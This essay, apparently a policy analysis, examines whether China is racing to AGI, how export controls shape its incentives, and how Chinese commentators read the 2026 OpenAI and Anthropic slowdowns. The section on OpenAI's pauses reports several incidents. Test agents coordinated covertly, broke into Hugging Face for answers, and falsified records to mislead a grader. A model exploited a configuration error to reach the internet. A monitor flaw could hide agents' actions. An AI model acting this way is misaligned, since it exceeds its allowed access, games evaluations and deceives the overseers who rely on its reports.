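Many people in Washington assume that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

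Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes that assumption in a paper called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but almost everyone who promotes the stronger versions of the race story is in the West. He says the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

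Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out evidence for this view in The Wire China in 2025. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. The top leaders had not made it a national target, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that the government's AI Plus initiative, its main plan for bringing AI into industry and public services, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions it only cautiously, saying that China will explore its "development paths".

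Policy documents are weak evidence, because a government that was racing might not announce it. Transformer also reports that China has made no concerted effort to centralize compute, which is stronger evidence. Chip controls cannot explain this, because a country with few chips has more reason to pool them than a country with many, since scattered chips cannot support one very large training run. Pooling would be difficult, though, when some of the chips are abroad, some are smuggled and the rest come from several makers. Beijing might also think that competing companies make faster progress than a state project would. Still, a government determined to reach AGI first would probably have tried to pool its chips.

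Those who do see a race can cite the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), who have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese companies have also rented, stockpiled and smuggled chips to keep up with American models. Chan (2026) takes a middle position in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. He told Congress that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI, and that they and the industry as a whole are running "several different AI races" in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in machines such as robots. He compares only one Chinese effort to the Manhattan Project, the drive for self-sufficiency in chips.

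The two sides disagree partly about the word "race". An article from the Lowy Institute calls the metaphor unsatisfactory because it suggests a finish line, with a winner and a loser. A Chinese lab can try to match each new American model without believing in a finish line, and the Chinese government can welcome the result without having asked for it. For an American official worried about the next Chinese model, what the lab does matters more than whether Beijing has adopted AGI as a goal.

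People on both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. Chinese reassurances deserve similar caution. In *From digital to embodied intelligence* (Lin and Chen, 2026), an interview for the state-run Global Times, the AI policy expert Gong Ke said that China "isn't seeking competition with any nation". How each country uses its money and chips is much better evidence than either remark.

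If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China trains smaller models than it could because it would rather put AI into factories and hospitals, China would be a less dangerous rival, but it would not be showing restraint, because it would have given up nothing for safety. The United States could still benefit from knowing this, since slowing down is less risky if China is not racing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls it a misunderstanding to think that China would press on to victory if America slowed.

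China's lack of interest may not last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold. Deliberate restraint could come under the same pressure, but a government that had chosen it would at least have a reason to consider how its rival might respond before changing course.

### Adaptive preferences

Chip controls may themselves have made China prefer spreading AI to building the most capable models. The philosopher Jon Elster described how this can happen in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. People with what he calls adaptive preferences stop wanting what they cannot have, without realizing that this is why they stopped, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

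Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning by experience. The difference shows when the options change. If the fox finds a ladder, it will probably want the grapes again, whereas a fox that had eaten the grapes and disliked them would leave them alone.

Another possibility is that China still wants to compete on scale, but export controls have made it more sensible to focus on other uses of AI for now. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, describes Chinese strategy in roughly this way. She told Transformer that Chinese laboratories, with fewer advanced chips and less money, would be unwise to rely entirely on scale, and that spreading AI through industry suits a country with many factories and plenty of industrial data.

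Chinese companies still want compute. They ordered two million H200s within weeks of learning that Washington would allow the sale. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. If the controls ended, these companies would probably start larger training runs as soon as their government let them buy the chips.

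The government's preference for Chinese chips is harder to classify. Elster argues that necessity has not shaped a want if the person is free to act otherwise. Beijing was free to accept the H200 and mostly refused it, so its preference was not sour grapes in his sense. It looks more like something learned from earlier cutoffs. In 2025 the United States banned even the H20, then allowed it again within a few months, and Chinese officials had good reason to expect that supplies would be cut off again.

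Elster was writing about individuals, but a government's aims depend on which ministries and companies have influence. Years of controls have given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market they would lose if Nvidia returned. They would lobby to keep it even if every official in Beijing privately preferred American chips. The push for self-reliance could therefore outlast the controls even if officials' beliefs didn't change.

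### Plans before and after October 2022

If the emphasis on spreading AI began before the first broad chip controls, the controls cannot have caused it. The table lists the main plans that Chan and Transformer discuss, along with a 2023 statement by the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body.

| Year | Plan or statement | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | National chip plan | Lead the world in all major parts of the chip industry by 2030 |
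| 2015 | Internet Plus | Spread internet technology through other industries |
| 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Lead the world in AI by 2030; use AI in manufacturing, health care and government |
| 2023 | Politburo statement | Pay attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks |
| 2025 | AI Plus | Spread AI through industry, science and public services |
| 2026 | Five-year plan | Explore paths to general AI; develop robots; take "extraordinary measures" on chips |

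The emphasis on adoption is older than the controls. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that AI Plus closely matches how the party thought about the technology six years earlier. But the wish to lead the world in AI is just as old. A Chinese official who cited the 2017 plan as evidence of peaceful economic aims would have to explain its target for 2030, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) linked to growing talk of an AI arms race.

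Self-sufficiency in chips was a goal long before 2022, but American restrictions made it far more urgent. Chan describes the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and the export controls of 2022 and 2023 as shocks that led Chinese policymakers to seek control of the entire supply chain. The focus on efficient models is even more a result of the controls. American laboratories also work on efficiency, but Chan says it is much more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

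The comparison cannot show what China would have chosen to do about frontier models if it had kept its access to chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls began, and governments then started to take large language models more seriously. The Politburo mentioned general AI the following April. If Chinese leaders were adapting to the loss of the best chips, their interest in general AI should have fallen. It seems to have grown, but ChatGPT may have raised it more than the controls lowered it.

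Some Chinese developers were also interested in scale before 2022. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion. Wu Dao used only a fraction of its parameters at a time, so this comparison exaggerates its relative size, but its developers were plainly not avoiding large models.

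Official support for spreading AI would probably continue if the export controls ended, because it began before them and serves economic goals that have not changed. But that would do little to help a US government hoping for slower frontier development. With plenty of chips, China could run AI in its factories and train much larger models at the same time, without changing its policy.

### No documented decision to withhold a model

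As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a Chinese laboratory or government agency delaying, limiting or withholding a capable model because it might pose the dangers that concern American safety researchers, such as escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon.

Chinese officials do discuss such dangers. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In September the government published the third version of its AI safety framework. It covers autonomous AI agents, cyberattacks by powerful models and systems that could learn to improve themselves, according to a Guardian report relayed in *Κίνα* by the Greek news site enikos.gr. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground with Anthropic's chief executive,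 Dario Amodei, than people might assume. But listing risks in a framework does not show that anyone has stopped a training run because of them.

Chinese regulators have delayed the release of models for other reasons. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after the government had cleared it. China's rules for such services cover matters like privacy and discrimination, but they are best known for requiring control of political content. Beijing would call this a safety measure too. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security listed threats to the political regime among the six main risks of AI. Delaying Ernie Bot limited something Beijing considered dangerous, but the danger was to the party's control of information, so the delay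 would do little to reassure Washington.

Chinese laboratories have published the weights of many of their best models, and no developer can recall a model once others have downloaded it. This suggests that the laboratories are not quietly cautious, since release decisions are a natural place for caution to show, even during a chip shortage. Chan also notes that tests by CAISI and others found Chinese models weaker than American ones in basic safety features, such as resistance to prompts designed to get around their safeguards.

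This is some evidence against restraint, but it is limited for two reasons. A laboratory that withheld a model might never mention it, particularly if it feared losing investors. Chinese laboratories may also have had less to withhold. Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the strongest American models, so Moonshot could have released it under the same safety standard that would have led an American company to withhold a stronger model.

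Moonshot and Z.ai may soon face a harder decision about whether to publish their weights. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for public release, and scaling01 forecasts that both companies will reach that level around the turn of the year. If either then kept its weights private and cited hacking as the reason, that would be the first documented case of its kind. A company that stopped publishing weights without giving that reason might only want to charge for access.

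### What Chinese experts say about slowing down

NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the Chinese government responded to Amodei's September proposal to slow frontier AI by warning against "fearmongering". The fullest statements by Chinese experts came from a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in early December. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays them from the South China Morning Post. Although the headline refers to "Chinese Leaders", the speakers were senior experts and advisers, not ministers.

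Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. But he made an exception for systems that could exceed the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals.

Gao's exception could be a basis for restraint, though it would not slow anyone until a system came close to those limits. Xue Lan, a moderator at the same session who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, a rule that applies only to systems known to be dangerous could take effect too late. A government that took the exception seriously would have to stop some way short of the limit, so its laboratories would slow down before anyone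 could prove that they needed to.

Gong Ke wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, instead of powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. His position is compatible with a good deal of regulation, but less so with slowing down to reassure a rival, because that reason for waiting comes from neither evidence about a particular model nor market demand.

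These statements should make an American analyst somewhat less inclined to explain a Chinese slowdown as restraint. They do not settle the matter, because the speakers do not control what the laboratories do, and a government open to a mutual slowdown might reject it in public to get better terms. If Beijing quietly chose to slow down, American officials who doubted this could still quote Gao.

The panelists were more hopeful about direct cooperation. In September the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI risks and a way to notify each other of incidents, but it is unclear whether either is working. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the November summit in Shenzhen. Gong proposed that the two sides agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. Washington could learn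 from such reports when a Chinese model had caused harm, but they would not cover a Chinese laboratory's decision not to train a model.

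## How American slowdowns are explained

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly stopped some of their own work and gave safety as the reason, which no Chinese laboratory is known to have done. An analyst in Beijing still has to decide whether to believe that explanation. The companies had other possible reasons, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the explanation harder to believe by calling for slower AI development and tighter chip controls in the same essay.

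### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the AI agents taking the test began to communicate through a shared software repository. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the answers. They then altered records of their actions to mislead the automated grader.

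In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.) Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time to secure its research systems and expand monitoring. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules call "critical". Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs tested the model's behavior and the new safeguards.

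OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Even after the pause, the new monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the compute used to run the models it covers. The product delay was short, though, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

The second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. Some reached the live internet through flaws that the company says it then repaired.

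Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

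Nothing in these accounts suggests that a security breach had disabled OpenAI's chips or training software. The company could have kept training and accepted the risk. If its account is true, both pauses count as restraint because it chose them to limit danger.

They are still weak evidence that OpenAI cares about danger for its own sake, because a company interested only in profit would probably have paused too. OpenAI's agents had attacked another business, and the attack could lead to lawsuits, frighten customers and invite regulation. If a cautious company had a 95% chance of pausing after such a breach and a purely commercial one had a 70% chance (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio would be about 1.36. An analyst who had thought there was a 20% chance that the company was cautious would then raise that estimate to about 25%.

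Product quality is hard to separate from safety here. A customer who uses an AI agent to repair code does not want it to attack a third party, so preventing such attacks makes the agent both safer and easier to sell. A shortage of compute is a less convincing explanation. Pausing training would free chips for paying customers, but a company that was very short of chips would be unlikely to add 20 percent to the cost of running its models.

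OpenAI resumed training when it had finished its repairs, regardless of what China or any other competitor did, so Beijing could not have prolonged the pause by pausing in return. Beijing would also have struggled to follow events, because OpenAI resumed on October 1 but did not announce it until October 23. Anyone relying on its public statements could have believed for three weeks that the pause was still in force.

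### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said Anthropic was delaying because it wanted a higher standard of safety before it trained the next generation. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

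He announced two other limits the same day. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

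Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but as of early December outsiders cannot know whether it will.

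Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering. If it had wanted the delay to make its shares more attractive, it would have announced the delay before the sale. Critics could argue instead that Anthropic held back bad news until it had the money, but that would explain only the timing of the announcement, not why it delayed training.

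A shortage of chips could explain the delay. A company without enough compute might postpone a large training run, use the chips to serve customers, and call the decision a safety measure. Holding back new models would also save compute, because a popular release attracts more use. Anthropic has ordered a great deal of computing power for the next decade, which makes a lasting shortage unlikely, but that capacity may not be available this winter. The staff transfers are better evidence against a shortage, since moving engineers to safety work does not free any chips. Technical trouble is also a weaker explanation for the transfers, unless the trouble was in the safeguards.

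No breach forced Anthropic to delay, so its delay should count as stronger evidence of deliberate restraint than OpenAI's pauses. New shareholders expect growth, and a purely commercial company would seldom announce a product delay in the weeks after its listing. But six weeks is a modest sacrifice. At the growth rate McGuire gives for frontier training, 4.2-fold a year, the compute needed for a leading model rises by about 18 percent in that time. Most evaluators say China trails by four to eight months, so six weeks is roughly a sixth to a third of that gap.

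Beijing could even see the pause in releases as another form of pressure. Chinese laboratories learn from American models, and they cannot copy models that are held back for safety. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same point about release delays in general.

### Slower AI and tighter chip controls

Amodei had explained the reasoning behind these steps on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents that behaved as badly as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but was more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed "pacing", meaning slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up, and said explicitly that this did not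 mean halting training.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
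3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

In the same essay, Amodei urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against chip smuggling, distillation and Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. The New Indian Express counted three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

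The two requests are compatible if a larger American lead gives American companies time to be careful. Amodei thought coordinated pacing could give safety researchers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Because he intended to keep that lead, a Chinese official could accept his account of the danger and still find nothing in the essay to reassure Beijing.

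Anthropic had made a similar argument in an earlier paper about AI leadership in 2028. It wrote that a lack of compute makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to keep up, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls and distilling American models. The company attributes China's lag to limited compute, wants those limits to remain, and asks others to accept that its own delay is voluntary. All three positions may be correct, but together they are a poor way to persuade a Chinese audience.

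Amodei was still asking for chip export controls when he announced the delay in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again called for both safety coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also backed three bills on chip controls.

### How China read the essay

Global Times, a state-run tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the tabloid said Amodei's true aim was to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and monopoly control of regulation, and to shut China out of global AI governance. Global Times also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

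Chinese analysts who made this case relied mainly on the chip request. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei concedes that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while promoting restrictions to slow China down. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics told Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that the demands were framed as safety but showed a desire to preserve the American advantage.

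Others saw a commercial motive. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, argued that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary technical lead into lasting rules that would hold others back. Liu Dian of Fudan University said the rules would slow the leaders' competitors more than the leaders, because established companies can afford audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers can. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with the free models that Chinese laboratories publish.

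Zhang also connected the essay to the share sale Anthropic was then preparing. He said that talk of a slowdown "could reframe any possible softening in revenue growth as 'responsible leadership'". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade similarly called safety a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge, in another Global Times report, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

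China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, combined these explanations. It said the American companies wanted to blunt China's advance, win favorable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But it also called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

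### Where the Chinese case holds up

The Chinese analysts described the chip request accurately, since Amodei openly wanted to keep China behind. Their inference about his motive is weaker, because someone who sincerely feared both runaway AI and a Chinese lead would have made the same two requests. Making both requests shows that he was not trying to reassure Beijing, but it is little evidence of whether he was trying to limit danger.

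Zhang's remark about revenue was a conjecture, since he spoke of a "possible" softening and gave no evidence of one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical article published the same week, Karpf (2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two consecutive profitable quarters. Strong results do not refute Zhang, because a company can prepare an excuse before it needs one. But his explanation would fit almost any result, because safety could be called an excuse if revenue growth slowed and good advertising if it did not.

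The timing also fits more than one account. Amodei published his essay the day after Anthropic's plans for the share sale became public, Global Times reports. It also came 17 days after METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, one of the two developments that he said had changed his mind. An analyst who checked only one of these dates could infer the wrong motive.

Global Times' strongest charge, for which it cited The Wall Street Journal, was that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work while Amodei urged the industry to do so. Global Times also listed the company's purchases: a $35 billion deal with the cloud company Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale, about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, and more than $100 billion to Amazon Web Services over ten years.

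These contracts are good evidence that Anthropic does not plan to stop growing. They are consistent with the essay, since Amodei had ruled out a halt and the same chips can be used to serve customers or run safety tests. The broader claim about Anthropic's conduct no longer held by the end of November, because by then the company had postponed its next flagship, held back new releases and moved staff to safety work. A Chinese analyst who had treated its inaction in September as proof of bad faith should count these later actions as evidence of good faith.

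Global Times extended the charge to OpenAI, citing the launch of Astra as proof that the company was not slowing down. It did not mention that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks in August. In Qi's article of September 16, the telecom expert Ma Jihua predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Four days later OpenAI began its second pause. Ma could fairly answer that repairing a security flaw for 11 days does not count as slowing down, and that Anthropic's six weeks are not much either. People can reasonably disagree about how large a slowdown has to be, but Ma would still be conceding that the companies stopped some work.

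The argument about newcomers has some merit, because fixed costs are harder on small companies. But Amodei proposed rules for companies at the frontier, where few small companies operate. The rules would more directly affect large American competitors, including some that might not slow down voluntarily.

### Americans who agree with Beijing

Many of these suspicions are common in the United States. David Sacks, a former White House official for AI, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic," he wrote in a post that Global Times quoted with approval. The American Conservative argued that pacing would create a cartel that benefited Anthropic, though it granted that Amodei might have some benevolent intentions.

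The magazine also questioned the independence of the evaluators. It reported that METR gets some funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but an already suspicious Chinese official would probably give its findings less weight after reading this.

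Even the phrase "Cold War playbook" had already appeared in the West, in a headline in The Decoder about an earlier essay by Amodei that called for mandatory testing of AI models.

American and Chinese critics both distrust Anthropic, which suggests that the distrust does not depend on hostility to the United States. Anyone can see that a company preparing a share sale might profit from looking responsible. But the critics reasoned from the same few public facts, and Global Times borrowed from the Americans, so an analyst should not count every critic as new evidence.

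The critics also disagree about who would lose. Sacks and The American Conservative accused Anthropic of seeking an advantage over other American companies, while Chinese commentators accused the United States of seeking an advantage over China. If the American critics are right, the proposal is meant to put other American companies at a disadvantage, which would make it an odd way to pursue American national strategy.

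Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions to Amodei's proposal that range from calling it a marketing ploy before the share sale to complaining that it falls far short of what the danger requires. The proposal's wording alone may not show whether it is insincere or timid.

### When companies pause and the president does not

On September 14, two days after the essay, President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The same day he said "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead of China.

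Tacit restraint works only if a rival can expect the other side to keep holding back. Anthropic can postpone its own training, but it cannot promise that OpenAI, Google or the Pentagon will do the same, and the president had announced that he did not want them to. Even a Chinese official who fully believed that Anthropic was delaying its training would have no reason to conclude that the United States was holding back.

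Competition between companies also limits how much one pause can slow a country. If only the leader pauses, and the others keep their pace, then:

delay to the national frontier = min(length of the pause, leader's head start over the runner-up)

Suppose that Anthropic is four weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor and pauses for six. The competitor reaches Anthropic's level after four weeks and then advances the American frontier, so the country loses four weeks rather than six. If the company that pauses is not in the lead, the pause does not slow the American frontier at all. A single company's pause can therefore be sincere and expensive for that company but barely change the American competition China faces, so an agreement among companies, Amodei's second step, would matter more to Beijing than any of the pauses so far.

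Government action since September has probably confirmed Chinese suspicions. The Commerce Department's November 19 rule restricted Chinese companies' access to data centers abroad, as Amodei had asked, although the department had its own reasons. The White House's only action on the pace of AI was a voluntary accord, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. From Beijing, it would look as though Washington had made Amodei's request about China binding but not his request for caution.

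Some Chinese commentators reject the idea that the companies and the government send separate signals. The experts in Qi's article saw the disagreement between company and government as superficial, since both wanted to preserve American dominance. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once AI is described as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business.

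This view implies that if Anthropic speaks for the United States when it asks for chip controls, it also does so when it delays a model. Commentators who explain the request as American strategy but the delay as a pursuit of profit show the habit Jervis described of attributing a rival's acts to its intentions only when those acts are unwelcome. They can reply that Washington acted on the chip request and rejected the slowdown. But by that test, Beijing should judge the United States by its government's actions, not Anthropic's.

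Stan reports that China's commerce ministry made the same mistake, answering a chief executive's personal post as though it were White House policy and calling the post further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. KPBS, however, connects the ministry's remarks that week to a warning about distillation from the FBI and two other American agencies, which would mean the ministry was answering the American government.

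### What Chinese officials may believe

Western readers can also attribute statements to the wrong source. Alberto writes that Xi Jinping called the essay a "Cold War playbook", but the phrase came from the Global Times editorial. That state-run tabloid does not print what the party forbids, but its editorials are not a record of what Xi or his advisers think.

The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. According to Global Times, he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. He did not say that the companies were lying about the risks or that their pauses were false. NDTV Profit's headline that China differed on the slowdown therefore somewhat overstated his remarks.

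An article by China's minister of state security, published in a magazine the same weekend, is also ambiguous. He wrote that some countries use national security as a pretext to restrict others' access to advanced technology. The Insider, a Russian news site relaying The Washington Post, says that he directly linked Amodei's initiative to the chip controls. But the passage it quotes does not mention the initiative, and the minister probably wrote his article before Amodei's essay came out, since the two were published within a day or so of each other. He may have been complaining only about the controls, as Chinese officials have done for years.

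Chinese officials would have had reasons to sound suspicious even if they privately believed the companies. Praising Amodei would have meant praising a man who wanted to cut off China's chips. Shortly before a summit at which Beijing wanted concessions, it would also have raised the question of why Chinese laboratories were not pausing. Dulles likewise sounded more suspicious of the Soviet Union in public than in private. Mild diplomatic language can also conceal deep distrust.

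A Chinese official can accept that AI is dangerous, agree to talk about it, and still doubt that Anthropic slowed down for that reason. The clearest signs that Chinese institutions took the danger seriously concern AI itself, not American motives. Tom's Hardware reports that China's standards agency, working with its internet regulator, has said AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control. China Daily mentioned the shared risks in the same article that accused the American companies of self-interest. Later in September, Beijing agreed to a dialogue with Washington on AI.

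The Chinese commentary of mid-September was also mostly about a proposal. It came before OpenAI's second pause and Anthropic's delay, so it can't be taken as Beijing's verdict on either. An official judging the September pause could start with a serious flaw that OpenAI found in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, while testing its own defenses. Brotli's developers have since published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions. A Chinese engineer could confirm from this that the security work was real, but not that OpenAI's training had stopped for 11 days.

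## How controls change the incentive to signal

Chip controls affect the evidence an analyst sees. They also change what each government gains by slowing AI development, or by pretending to, and therefore how much restraint there is to detect.

### Cooperation from a weak position

Political scientists use the word "reassurance" for a state's attempts to convince another that their goals are compatible. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains why this is hard for a rising state. A hostile state that is still weak has reason to cooperate, both because stronger states can stop it from doing much else and because they would try to contain it before it grew if it revealed its aims. A friendly state would cooperate too, so the stronger states learn little from cooperation. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which mostly worked within American-led institutions.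 Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same, because good behavior let its economy keep growing without provoking containment.

If China were racing but had few chips, it would also gain by presenting its slow pace as caution. It would give up nothing, since it could go no faster, and it might persuade Washington to sell it more chips.

In his 2013 dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder describes two "screening mechanisms" that a stronger state can use to make cooperation more informative. It can retrench by withdrawing from a region, which lets a hostile state pursue its aims there immediately. Or it can hedge by applying limited containment to a rising state even if that state cooperates. A hostile state then can't avoid containment entirely by hiding its aims, so it has less reason to hide them.

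An example with invented payoffs shows how both work. Suppose a hostile state would gain 10 by pursuing its aims openly now but lose 8 to containment. It would get 6 by cooperating until it is strong.

| Policy of the stronger state | Payoff from acting now | Payoff from waiting | Hostile state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain only open hostility | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6 | Wait |
| Retrench, which raises the gain from acting now to 15 | 15 − 8 = 7 | 6 | Act |
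| Hedge, at a cost of 5 to cooperative states as well | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6 − 5 = 1 | Act |

Under the first policy every hostile state cooperates, so cooperation is no evidence of friendly aims. Under the other two, a state that still cooperates is probably friendly. Real states would not all have the same payoffs, so some hostile states might keep cooperating even then. If retrenchment led 70 percent of hostile states and no friendly states to stop cooperating, the likelihood ratio for continued cooperation would be 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3. An analyst who had put the probability that a state was friendly at 0.2 would raise it to about 0.45 if the state kept cooperating.

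Chip controls look like hedging, since they apply to China however it behaves. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) implies that this should make Chinese signals more honest, because a racing China gains less by faking caution if Washington will keep the controls anyway. But the hostile state in Yoder's model reveals itself through its actions. If controls leave a racing laboratory too short of chips to go any faster, they remove the behavior that would have shown the country was racing.

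In Yoder's model, the stronger state retrenches by giving way in one region, so a mistake does it limited harm. The counterpart with export controls would be to loosen them and watch what Chinese laboratories did with the chips, but a mistake there could do more harm. Amodei told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk in early 2025 that a company with enough chips can "make model after model", whereas a supplier can cut off rented computing power at once.

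Governments seem not to have used either method deliberately. Yoder's dissertation examines four cases of great powers in decline, including Britain's retreat from the Western Hemisphere around 1900, and finds that leaders were largely unaware of how much they could learn this way. Britain's disputes with the United States in the region mattered far more to the Americans. After those disputes ended in America's favor, Britain nonetheless learned that the two countries had largely compatible goals.

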